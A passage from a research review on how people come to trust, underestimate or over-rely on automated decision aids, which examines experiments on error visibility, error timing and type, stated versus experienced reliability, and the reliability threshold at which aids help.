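In Experiment 3, the researchers left the detector's mistakes visible and told students that it sometimes errs because tree shading can look like a human figure. After the first 100 slides, students also saw the detector's cumulative performance. The explanation increased trust and reliance as much for inferior detectors as for superior ones.

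Because the explanation left the detector's accuracy unchanged, this is good evidence that information about a machine can change reliance without any change in actual reliability. The effect on perceived reliability is less clear. Students had seen the detector's record at the halfway point, so they had a sound basis for estimating its accuracy regardless of why they thought it erred. They may have felt more comfortable with a machine whose errors they understood without thinking it made fewer. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation would then have raised trust through process (how the automation works) rather than performance.

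The proposed mechanism also does not easily account for the explanation's effect. Tree shading explains false alarms, but not why the aid missed a soldier in plain view. If such misses were the main cause of distrust, explaining false alarms should have done little to restore trust. Students may have taken the explanation as a general excuse for the aid's limits, or the reminder that errors were normal may have been enough.

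Raising reliance on good and bad detectors alike can reduce overall accuracy. Suppose the explanation leads an extra 20 students in every 100 to choose the detector's answers. If students are 80% accurate, average accuracy on the rewarded slides rises by two points with the 90% detector and falls by four points with the 60% detector. The loss is twice the gain whatever the students' error rate, provided one detector makes half as many errors as they do and the other makes twice as many. The explanation would therefore raise overall accuracy only if superior detectors were more than twice as common as inferior ones.

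That condition may often hold, because organisations have little reason to buy a detector that errs twice as often as their staff. But a detector that outperformed staff in testing can do worse than them in fog or unfamiliar terrain, and a reassuring explanation would then make users slower to stop relying on it.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* concludes from these studies that trust and reliance depend on whether a system's errors "can be well-explained". The studies do not support the word "well", because the researchers did not evaluate the quality of the explanation, as the review notes. They found that an explanation could raise trust in the detector even when that trust was unwarranted.

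A better explanation would help users predict which answers are wrong. Even the remark about trees might help a little, since a user could recheck an answer of "present" on a wooded slide and accept it on a slide of a bare hillside. But students couldn't use this knowledge in the reward choice, because they had to take all of the detector's answers or none.

Later research has found both results. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned the false-alarm rate of an automatic target recogniser trusted it more than people who did not. Their trust was no lower when the rate was high, although the researchers had expected false alarms to be more noticeable than misses. This resembles the 2003 result but is weaker evidence of unwarranted trust, because the researchers kept the system's overall reliability the same at both false-alarm rates, so equal trust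 may have been correct.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency (roughly, information about how a system reaches its advice) helped people use automation more accurately, while information about the automation's confidence did not. It also links well-calibrated trust to skill in predicting the automation's errors. On that view, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, rather than by whether it raises trust in general.

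### From trust ratings to team accuracy

The 2003 experiments are good evidence that hiding a superior detector's individual answers can improve reliance on it, and that explaining a detector's errors can increase reliance whether or not that reliance is warranted. In both cases, people treated equally accurate detectors differently because they had different information about them.

According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the students' trust predicted their reliance, and the explanation raised both. This is what one would expect if the explanation increased reliance by increasing trust, but it does not establish that trust caused the change. The explanation might also have increased reliance directly, for instance by giving students something to write when they had to justify choosing the machine. Students who generally like machines might also give higher trust ratings and choose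 the detector more often, without their trust causing their reliance.

Replacing "trust" with "perceived reliability" requires another inference, because the explanation in Experiment 3 may have changed how students felt about the detector more than their estimate of its accuracy. The researchers were cautious about the trust ratings, and the abstract of *The role of trust in automation reliance* ends by calling for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust.

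The largest gap is that the reported results do not compare perceived and actual reliability as predictors of team accuracy. They cover only trust, confidence and reliance, including the choice of whose answers would earn the reward. Students who saw the detector's answer only after giving their own could not use it on that slide, so their score over the 200 slides was their unaided accuracy. The student and the detector produced a joint result only through the reward choice, and even then each student's expected accuracy was either their own or the detector's.

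In one of the group's earlier experiments, 81% of students chose their own answers over those of a far better detector. Suppose that students are 80% accurate and that 19% of them choose the detector, whatever its accuracy. Replacing a 60% accurate detector with a 90% accurate one would raise average accuracy from 76.2% to 81.9%, a gain of 5.7 points. Persuading everyone to choose the better detector would then add another 8.1 points, so in this example changing people's choices raises accuracy more than improving the detector does.

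The formula in the introduction implies that the order reverses if enough students, say half, choose the detector to begin with. So even complete data on the reward choices would not establish a general rule about which matters more.

Correcting people's beliefs about the detector is not always enough to persuade them to choose it. Some students refused it because they wanted to earn the reward through their own work, and a more accurate estimate of its reliability would have done little to change their choice.

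*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, the earlier experiment with 60%, 75% and 90% accurate detectors, did measure users' errors with a detector in use. Students saw the detector's advice before they answered, so it could affect their accuracy. But they were also told about the detector's reliability early in the task. Because stated and actual reliability rose and fell together, the experiment could not separate the effect of believing that a detector was 90% accurate from the effect of its being 90% accurate.

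To test the claim, researchers would have to vary actual and perceived reliability independently. They could give a 90% accurate detector to some people who believe it is 90% accurate and to others who believe it is 70% accurate, and do the same with a 70% accurate detector. They would then have to score the decisions people make while seeing the detector's answers.

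## Since 2002: which machine errors users notice and remember

The 2003 experiments showed that visible errors can spoil trust in a good detector, but not why. The perfect automation schema suggests an explanation based on memory. Users expect the machine to be nearly perfect, so an error draws their attention while routine successes go unnoticed. Later, they recall the error more easily than the successes. When they estimate the machine's reliability from the cases that come to mind, errors are over-represented and the estimate is too low.

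The explanation uses two ideas from cognitive psychology. One concerns memory for events that violate a schema, a mental outline of how things of a certain kind usually go. The other is availability, Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 term for the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Research on schemas only partly supports the explanation, which requires users to recall an aid's errors better than its successes. If they recalled both equally well, their estimates would be right on average. Bellezza and Bower (1981) note that theorists agreed that information fitting a schema is easier to store, but that several studies had found, somewhat surprisingly, that people recall it no better than information that doesn't fit. One proposal was that memory attaches a special tag to information that doesn't fit. Experiments on memory for stories did find better recall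 for deviations that bore on a character's goal, and an aid's error usually bears on what its user is trying to do.

### Three ways for an error to count extra

Suppose that each error has *k* times as much influence on a user's estimate as each success. For an aid with actual reliability *r*,

estimated reliability = *r* / (*r* + *k* × (1 − *r*))

If *k* is 1, the user's estimate is correct. If *k* is 2, the user estimates that a 90% reliable aid is 82% reliable, and if *k* is 4, 69% reliable.

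Errors can gain this extra influence if users notice a larger share of errors than of successes, remember a larger share of the ones they notice, or count each remembered error more heavily. *k* is the product of the error-to-success ratios for noticing, remembering and weighing, so the estimate alone doesn't reveal where the distortion arose. Someone who remembers everything but counts each error double will say 82%, and so will someone who weighs cases equally but remembers errors twice as often. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence of biased memory, and most studies since 2002 have recorded only estimates, trust ratings or behaviour.

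### Successes that nobody counts

In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people operate a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They kept a drifting square inside a box while a collision-avoidance system displayed "AVOID" whenever it detected a deer. Participants could check the system by holding down the spacebar, which showed the view outside but prevented them from steering the square. Sanchez divided the hour into 240 fifteen-second periods, and the system was wrong in 11 of them, which made it 95.4% reliable. Most participants estimated its reliability as lower than that.

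In 179 of the 240 periods, there was no deer and no alarm. Sanchez counted each of these as a correct answer, but for a participant nothing had happened. Without them, the system's record is 50 correct detections and 11 errors, or 82%. A participant with a perfect memory and no bias against machines could therefore have badly underestimated the system by not counting the silent periods as successes. Sanchez suggests instead that participants may have expected too much of the system, and the estimates fit either explanation.

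Users can also overlook errors that don't lead to a wrong decision. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) asked people to use an automated forecast to decide whether to close a school. The school should close if at least six inches of snow fell. If the forecast is three inches and five fall, the forecast is off by two inches, but the school rightly stays open, so users have little reason to remember the error. If the forecast is four inches and six fall, the error is the same size, but the school stays open when it should have closed.

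Changes in reliability are harder to notice than single errors. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with aids that began at 75% or 90% reliability. The aids then either stayed the same or got worse by 5% or 10% without warning, and the researchers recorded when participants first reported a change. An aid that falls from 90% to 85% makes, on average, 15 errors in a hundred decisions instead of 10. But an aid that stays at 90% will, by chance, make 13 or more errors in a hundred decisions about one time in five. Even someone who noticed and remembered every error would therefore often be unsure whether the aid had changed.

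### Few direct tests of memory

Researchers have hardly ever asked users to recall a machine's errors, although such recall is the central step in the explanation. In the closest test, *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) examined whether people could remember which ideas, and which elaborations of those ideas, they had produced with an AI. They correctly identified the source of an idea 92.4% of the time when they had worked without AI throughout, but only 37.7% of the time when they had used AI for the idea and elaborated it alone. They also overestimated their accuracy.

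A user who compares an aid's record with their own from memory has to remember who gave which answer. If they misremember, they may credit themselves with some of the aid's successes. But a surprising error might be much easier to attribute than an ordinary creative idea.

Researchers could test the memory explanation directly by showing participants some of the slides again after a session with the soldier detector and asking whether the detector had been right about each. If the explanation is correct, participants should remember the detector's errors better than its successes, and those with the largest difference should give the lowest estimates of its reliability.

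Without such a test, the evidence about memory is indirect. In an experiment by Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers (2004), which the dissertation summarises, younger adults gave similar estimates for an 80% reliable aid and a 60% reliable one, though older adults did tell them apart. If *k* were fixed at 2, the estimates for the two aids should have been about 67% and 43%.

But if surprise makes errors memorable, *k* should fall as errors become more common. With a *k* of 3 for the 80% aid and 1 for the 60% aid, the estimates would be 57% and 60%, slightly lower for the more reliable aid. The memory explanation can therefore fit the result, but only with values of *k* that nobody has measured.

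Lee and Moray's first pasteurization study, published in 1992, provides some support for a changing *k*. According to Sanchez, a failure after a period of good operation lowered trust significantly, but a failure after other failures had little effect. During a long run of failures, trust even began to rise, perhaps because operators had grown used to a faulty system. Operators rated their trust as they worked, so the ratings show that an error's impact depends on what came before it, but not that operators later remembered the surprising failures better.

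### Errors on easy cases

Dzindolet's group had conjectured that users quickly lose trust in an aid that fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this in two experiments on detecting targets with an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, it made errors only on difficult trials for some participants and on both kinds for the rest. The researchers also varied whether the errors on easy trials were misses or false alarms.

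In both experiments, participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials, which they could manage without it, trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials. This worsened their performance because the difficult trials were where they most needed help. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

This is good evidence that some errors reduce trust more than others, but it doesn't show at which stage this happens. Users notice more of the easy errors, and that alone could explain the whole effect.

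Two later findings make this less likely. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it erred on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible", according to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Raux and Dreyfuss found the same pattern in people's estimates of accuracy. If the description alone changes the estimate, people must be drawing a conclusion from the error as well as noticing it. Both studies also measured perceived reliability itself, whereas Madhavan and colleagues measured trust and agreement.

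Such a conclusion can be sensible. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that their detector is faulty. A working detector misses 2% of easy targets and 30% of hard ones, and a faulty one misses 20% and 40%. After one miss on a hard target, the chance that the detector is faulty rises only to about 13%, because working detectors miss hard targets nearly as often. After one miss on an easy target, it rises to about 53%.

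If an aid is built differently from a person, its errors on easy cases are weak evidence of how it will perform on hard ones. A user who generalised from them would lose accuracy, as Madhavan's participants did.

People also seem to rate a machine by the kind of mistake it makes more than by how often it repeats the mistake. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated AI systems that looked for people in series of images. Correct performance received an average rating of 95.0. The average was 66.2 when the AI missed someone in a way that participants could find plausible, and 53.9 when the miss was implausible. Ratings were somewhat higher if the AI missed the person in only two images, but once it had done so in three, further misses made no significant difference, even when there were ten in all. Anyone tallying errors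 would have gone on lowering the rating. (The participants were rating the AI's performance, though, and not estimating a percentage.)

### Errors near the end

Recent events are usually easier to recall than older ones, so an estimate based on ease of recall should show a recency effect. In a second experiment, Sanchez tested this with 60 people aged 18 to 24 and 60 aged 65 to 75. The aid made the same 11 errors for everyone, but for some participants they fell in the first half of the hour, for others in the second half, and for the rest throughout.

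Participants trusted the aid least when its errors came in the second half. Their average estimate of its reliability was also lowest then, but only because of the older adults. The younger adults also trusted the aid less after late errors, but the timing did not affect their estimates, which is difficult to explain by selective recall. Perhaps the older adults remembered the first half hour less well and relied more on the second. They scored lower on a test of short-term memory, but Sanchez did not link those scores to the estimates.

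The timing of the last error cannot explain the result on its own. That error came at minute 58 both for participants whose errors were spread throughout the hour and for those whose errors all came late, yet the late group trusted the aid less. The groups also differed in how concentrated the errors were in the final half hour, when the aid was right in about 91% of periods for the late group and in every period for participants whose errors came early. The late group had also just had half an hour of perfect operation, which, as Sanchez points out, may have raised their expectations and made the errors more jarring. Recency and disappointment could each explain the lower trust, and separating them would require a group that had late errors without a perfect start.

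Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, removed most of this build-up by using very short sessions. They showed a classifier's labels for 14 images to 364 people, who played either a military operator or a social-media moderator. Except in a control group, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or somewhere between. Trust depended on the error's timing and severity, even though timing did not affect the classifier's accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by ordering outputs so that a session ends well.

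Studies disagree on whether late errors damage trust more than early ones. Freel and colleagues cite one study in which a robot lost more trust when it failed at the end of a task than when it failed earlier, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning than at the end. An early error may affect how people interpret everything that follows, and a late one is still fresh in their memory when they fill in the questionnaire. Which does more damage probably depends on the length of the session and the seriousness of the error.

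In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a task in which an aid helped them recognise images they had seen before, and they rated their trust in it immediately after each trial. Failures changed trust more than successes did. Participants had little time to forget either, so they must have been giving failures extra weight as they happened. They also showed outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out, and a contrast effect, in which an event counts for more or less depending on what preceded it.

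### Misses against false alarms

False alarms are conspicuous because the machine does something, whereas users discover a miss only by looking or by suffering the consequences. The studies that Sanchez reviews nevertheless differ on which error does more harm to perceived reliability. In a driving simulator, Gupta, Bisantz and Singh (2001) found lower trust in a skid warning that tended to come too early, which they counted as a false alarm, than in one that tended to come too late. Dixon and Wickens (2003) gave people a 67% reliable aid for spotting system failures on a simulated drone. Participants underestimated its reliability whichever error it made, but they rated it lower when all its errors were misses. The following year, when Dixon and Wickens told participants roughly how reliable the aid would be and whether it would tend toward false alarms or misses, the type of error made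 no difference to trust.

Effort may account for some of the disagreement. Users of the miss-prone drone aid had to keep watching the gauges themselves. In a 2004 study by Johnson, false alarms created the extra work because checking one took an additional step, and older adults gave lower reliability estimates for the aid that mostly raised false alarms. Sanchez made the penalties for misses and false alarms equal, but not the effort. Users of the miss-prone system had to look for deer during the three quarters of the hour when no alarm was showing, and they trusted the system less than users of the false-alarm-prone one did. Their estimates of its reliability were no lower, so trust again did not match perceived reliability.

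The type of error had its clearest effect on what people did. Participants with the false-alarm-prone system checked the window more when an alarm was showing, and those with the miss-prone system checked more when none was. Among younger participants whose system's errors were spread across the hour, both groups learned within the first half hour how far to trust the absence of an alarm. But those with the miss-prone system kept checking its alarms, which had never been false, well into the second half hour.

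Participants with the false-alarm-prone system also avoided more obstacles and steered better, even though the two systems were equally reliable and participants gave similar estimates of their reliability. Neither actual nor perceived reliability could have predicted the difference in team performance, because it depended on which answers people had to check and how much of the hour they spent checking.

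Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made misses and false alarms equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. Trust then fell by similar amounts for both, as it had in the second experiment by Madhavan and colleagues, but the type of error still affected behaviour. Participants acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. Some earlier differences in trust therefore seem likely to have come from how noticeable the errors were. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines perceived reliability rather than trust, varying both how noticeable an aid's errors are and how much time people spend with it. It assesses users' calibration separately from their sensitivity to differences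 in reliability, which is useful because noticeable errors could lower every estimate without making good and bad aids harder to tell apart.

### Measuring the schema

If the perfect automation schema makes errors stand out, people who hold it more strongly should lose more trust when an aid fails. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015; usually cited under Merritt's name) tested this with a questionnaire. One scale measured high expectations of automation, and the other measured all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation "either works perfectly or not at all" (*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*). In two studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust.

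The two scales were only weakly related. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but people with higher expectations did not. This result fits poorly with the memory explanation, under which people with the highest expectations should be the most surprised by errors and so lose the most trust.

All-or-none thinking suggests another way that errors could lead to distrust. Someone who believes that a machine either works or doesn't will take a single error as proof that it doesn't, even if they don't remember the error especially well and haven't forgotten the machine's successes. This resembles the reasoning of a user who suspects a fault after the machine misses something easy, but it rests on a cruder idea of how machines fail.

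In 2023, Gibson, Capiola and colleagues reported that the scales used in the 2015 studies had shown poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions meant to measure the same thing did not agree well. This inconsistency weakens correlations, so the studies may have missed a real effect of high expectations. Gibson and colleagues wrote a more consistent questionnaire, but it was only about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found an aid, whether they intended to rely on it and how willing they were to endorse it.

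People may also no longer expect machines to outperform human helpers. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants assessed loan applications, X-ray images or an industrial process with help from a person, an AI or a conventional decision-support system. They trusted the person more in all three settings. Rieger and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with a simulated X-ray task, describing the adviser as a human expert, an AI or a human novice. Participants perceived the expert as most reliable, followed by the AI and then the novice. They forgave errors by all three equally.

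Ranking an AI above a novice and below an expert is consistent with the 2002 results, because the students who had expected a machine to outdo a human aid were comparing it with another student. But participants forgave the AI's errors as readily as the novice's, even though they expected more of the AI. Under the memory explanation, its errors should have been more surprising and more damaging. This finding and the 2015 studies are separate lines of evidence against the idea that high expectations make errors damaging.

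### The memory explanation without perfect machines

An error can stand out even if users don't expect machines to be perfect. When an aid is right 95% of the time, its errors stand out because they are rare. An error can also be memorable because the case was easy, because it caused a collision or because it happened a minute ago. The later steps of the explanation could therefore work without the first. Users would still recall errors more easily than successes and underestimate the aid's reliability.

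This version applies equally to people. An expert who is right 95% of the time errs as rarely as an equally reliable machine, so users should underestimate the expert too. This agrees with the equal forgiveness Rieger and colleagues found, but it no longer explains why students disused automated aids more than human ones, which was the schema's original purpose. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still offered the schema in 2025 as a possible reason people underestimate automation, although the schema is no longer needed to explain underestimation alone.

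Weather forecasts are a useful check on the idea that shattered expectations explain underuse, because people already know that forecasts are sometimes wrong. In Short's two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people reported high trust in both 70% and 90% reliable forecasts, though somewhat more in the latter. They still tended to follow the 90% reliable forecasts less than they should have. So people can underuse a machine that they trust and never thought perfect, which neither shattered expectations nor a low opinion of the machine would explain.

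Warning people that a machine makes mistakes does not always stop them from underestimating it, so expectations of perfection probably don't fully explain the problem. The students in the 2003 experiments had such a warning and still came to distrust a reliable detector. Sanchez told every participant that the collision-avoidance system was "very reliable, but not perfect", showed them examples of both kinds of error and let them experience one of each in training, but most still underestimated the system's reliability.

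## Since 2007: experiments that separate belief from measured reliability

People who think highly of an aid often perform well with it, but their opinion may not be the cause. Suppose every user is 75% accurate alone and lets the aid make half of the decisions, regardless of their opinion of it. They will average 82.5% accuracy with a 90% reliable aid and 67.5% with a 60% reliable one. If they also estimate the better aid's reliability at 80% and the poorer one's at 55%, higher estimates will accompany higher scores even though the estimates did not affect any decisions.

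A correlation can also appear when everyone has the same aid. Over 40 decisions, a 90% reliable aid makes four errors on average, but about one user in five will see two or fewer, and about one in five will see six or more. Someone whose aid makes two errors has good reason to rate it higher than someone whose aid makes six. The user who sees two errors will also score five points more on average (85% against 80%), so good luck raises both the user's belief in the aid and their score.

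Researchers can separate the effects of belief and actual reliability by changing what people believe about an aid while keeping the aid the same, or by changing the aid itself. A more reliable aid can raise team accuracy directly, because more of the answers that users accept are right, and indirectly, because users may rely on it more. Belief can affect accuracy only indirectly, by changing how often users follow the aid and how carefully they check it.

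An experiment on belief can therefore find no effect for uninteresting reasons. The description of the aid may fail to change what people believe, or the change may wear off after a few trials. Even if users rely on the aid more, their accuracy will barely change when the aid is about as accurate as they are and they cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The same aid with different introductions

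A written description can easily change how reliable people expect an automated system to be. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, asked 53 students how often they expected automated systems in general to work as intended, and the average was about 89%. The students then read one of two descriptions of an automated warehouse system, which differed in their accounts of the company's history, the technology, the testing and the expected performance. Students who read the favourable description expected the system to work 95% of the time, and those who read the unfavourable one expected 72%. Estimates also varied much more among students who read the unfavourable description, perhaps because "not very good" could mean a wider range of reliabilities than "nearly perfect".

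In further experiments, Mayer and colleagues had people use automated systems after reading descriptions of this kind. At first, people's expectations affected how much they depended on the automation. This effect lasted through some successes and failures but disappeared with experience. By then, the system's false alarms influenced people more.

Such descriptions may change more than perceived reliability. One presented a collision-avoidance system as a prototype and another as a proven industrial product. Even a driver who expects a prototype to fail rarely might hesitate to rely on it, because nobody knows how it will fail.

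Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, came closer to varying only the stated reliability. Their participants matched barcodes and dispatched trucks in a simulated warehouse, where an aid advised them on the trucks. The aid was always 75% reliable, but the researchers told different groups it was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. They ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four.

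At first, people expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. Those told 60% kept underestimating it until the end of both experiments. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, those told the correct figure underestimated it too. Those told 90% had the most accurate beliefs, even though that figure was false. After the first day, their estimates did not differ from the true figure.

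Two errors that cancel out could produce this pattern. Suppose users count each of the aid's errors one and a half times, so that experience alone would suggest a reliability of about 67%. If their final estimate gives one third of the weight to the introduction and two thirds to experience, the three groups would end up at about 74%, 69% and 64%. (These figures are illustrative, not the participants' estimates.) If something like this happened, the group that had heard 90% was no better at judging the aid, because its overcounting of errors happened to offset the exaggerated figure it started with.

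Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that the false introductions made little difference to people's use of the automation, which generally stayed the same or increased with experience. This is among the best evidence against the idea that perceived reliability controls behaviour, because the 60% introduction lowered people's estimates of reliability and kept them low for days.

This result does not show that belief never matters. People doing two jobs at once may find an aid worth following even if they think it is right only two-thirds of the time. In Dzindolet's framework, every group may have judged the aid more useful than working alone. An introduction that convinced people the aid was no better than guessing might have had a much larger effect.

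An earlier experiment suggests that a label matters most when the aid performs poorly. As Mayer and colleagues describe it, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) had people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid labelled either "expert" or "novice". When the aid was 90% reliable, the label did not affect how often people followed it. When it was 70% reliable, people at first followed the "expert" more often than the "novice", but they followed the "expert" less after working with it. Both this experiment and those by Mayer and colleagues found an early effect that faded, so it is not surprising that Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences over several days.

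### Telling users about an aid's errors

People may respond differently to an aid's reliability when they are told it than when they learn it through use, even if the figure is 75% in both cases. Chen, Xiong and colleagues point out in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* that studies of decision-making regularly find differences between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience. Most automation research had let people discover reliability by using the aid, but an employer or manufacturer may simply tell them. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two ways of learning directly, in an experiment with warnings about phishing (fraudulent messages or sites that imitate real ones).

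Telling people how reliable an aid is has helped in some experiments and made no difference in others. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation by Schuler (2024), reviews several of them. In a 2009 study by Wang and colleagues, an aid for telling friends from enemies was always right when it identified a friend but often wrong when it gave its other answer. People who knew how often that other answer was right relied on the aid more appropriately than people who did not. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants what share of malfunctions an automatic monitor would catch, but these participants performed no better than those in an earlier study who had not been told.

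The kind of reliability figure may explain the difference. A user looking at an alarm needs to know how often alarms are right, which can't be determined from the share of faults the machine detects. When faults are rare, a machine can detect nearly all of them and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Bagheri and Jamieson also compared people from two separate studies, so other differences between the groups could have hidden a benefit.

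Warning people that automation is imperfect can also make them react less strongly to its mistakes. Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) found that pilots who knew an automated traffic system was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less after errors than pilots who did not know. Both groups used the same system, so the information caused the difference. It helped the pilots only if the system was reliable enough to justify their continued reliance.

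Better information may also leave accuracy unchanged. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 70 people looked for mines in sonar images with the help of a target recogniser. It was right on 83% of the images throughout, but raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one block and 24% in another. People who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine when false alarms were more common, while those who knew kept a steadier standard. Knowing about the change did not make people better at telling mines from other objects.

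Participants had very little to gain from relying on the recogniser more. By their second block without it, they were 84% accurate, about the same as the recogniser, and they scored 81% and 82% with its help. To do much better, they would have had to work out which of its answers were wrong, which they could not do from the overall rate of false alarms.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested whether the wording of a reliability statement matters. Thirty people sat in a simulated self-driving car that approached an intersection in fog and suggested either braking or going straight. The participants had seven seconds to choose. The suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Before each drive, a message described either the system's chance of success or its chance of failure. The same system could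 be described as having "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or a relatively low chance of failure.

Whether the messages were worded positively or negatively had no significant effect on trust, perceived reliability or behaviour. The system's reliability clearly affected both trust and perceived reliability. Average trust was 3.09, 3.40 and 4.05 out of 5 at 50%, 75% and 100% reliability. However, the messages also described the chances of success more favourably as reliability rose, from "low" to "absolutely high", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the system's performance from the effect of the information in the messages.

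Compliance (doing what the system suggested) also rose sharply with reliability, from 52% to 76% to 100% across the three groups, but this is very weak evidence that people relied more on the better systems. Participants chose correctly in 98% of all drives, usually because they could see for themselves whether a pedestrian was there. Anyone who always chose correctly would have had nearly the same compliance rates, 50%, 75% and 100%, without relying on the system at all.

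### How reliable an aid must be to help

More studies have changed the aid itself, and their results are more consistent. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect diagnostic aid and without one. They scored each comparison 1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the study had tested several levels of reliability, and performance at one level differed even from performance at another that already differed from working without the aid. Scores rose with the aid's reliability, which accounted for 41% of the variation in scores. The fitted line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

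Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help. Other accounts, including Wickens and Colcombe (2007), put the threshold nearer 75%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, their paper, adds that people may keep relying on an aid below the threshold even though they would do better to ignore it.

This persistence matters for interpreting the 70% threshold, which depends on how people typically respond to poor aids as well as on the aids themselves. A poor aid cannot lower the accuracy of someone who ignores it completely, unless it distracts them. So if performance falls below the unaided level, people must be following the aid too often or giving it too much attention.

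Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which users had seen the aid make errors or at least knew that it could. Their threshold therefore applies to people whose beliefs about the aid's reliability were not wildly wrong, and can't be used to predict what would happen if users thought a 60% reliable aid was perfect.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, meaning the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. This avoids treating a result just short of statistical significance as no result at all. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained the line

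effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

At 90% reliability the line gives an effect size of 1.76, which is very large by the usual standards. At 75% it gives 0.69, at 65% it crosses zero, and at 60% it gives −0.37, a modest loss.

That crossing point is close to the earlier one but very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, no crossing point could be calculated. So the evidence that more reliable aids help more is much stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold.

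Rein and colleagues had another difficulty when they applied the result to the conflict-prediction program. Its reliability was above the interval if they counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly did not flag as a correct answer, and below it if they counted none of them. The same problem arose with the silent periods in Sanchez's tractor experiment. Measured reliability can depend so heavily on which silences count as successes that "70% reliable" means little unless researchers specify them.

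A 2025 experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* varied both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Participants judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, either alone or with suggestions that were right 82% or 50% of the time, the latter no better than chance. Aids helped on difficult shapes, but even correct suggestions generally did not let people process the shapes more efficiently than they did alone.

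At first each aid had its own session and its own on-screen figure, and participants received feedback after every trial, so they had a good chance to learn which aid was better. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random. The aid's reliability then affected performance less, and whether the particular suggestion was right mattered more. One would expect this if part of the benefit of a reliable aid comes from users knowing that it is reliable. Users who cannot easily learn this would lose that part and keep only the direct benefit of seeing more correct answers.

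The researchers in the original experiment removed four of the 36 participants because they were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign of not engaging in the task. But someone who sensibly followed that aid on every difficult shape would have been wrong every time it was wrong, and still right 82% of the time overall. Removing such people could have made a reliable aid look less useful than it was.

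### Seventeen Army aviators

In a US Army study, aviators did not use automation more when it was more reliable, contrary to what we would expect if reliability affects results partly through reliance. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

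The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels. Neither their general tendency to trust, measured before the trials, nor their trust in this automation, measured after each trial, predicted how much they used it. The task and their workload mattered more. They handed over tracking and fuel management more often than communications or system monitoring, and they accepted prompts more often when their workload was high. Each additional ten percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher.

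Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both levels of reliability as good enough for a busy cockpit. That is plausible, but the researchers did not ask them how reliable they thought the automation was. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference. The two levels differed in how quickly and how closely the automation did its work, which could be hard to judge in five minutes while doing several other things. Seventeen people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of either trust or reliability.

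The study is more convincing as a warning against using trust questionnaires to predict use. If trust had been the main influence on use, even a small sample would probably have shown some relationship between the two. The aviators also reported no lower workload when the automation was on, and Ranes and colleagues infer that they kept watching it. If so, the time automation is switched on is an incomplete measure of reliance, because a pilot who constantly checks the automation relies on it less than one who doesn't.

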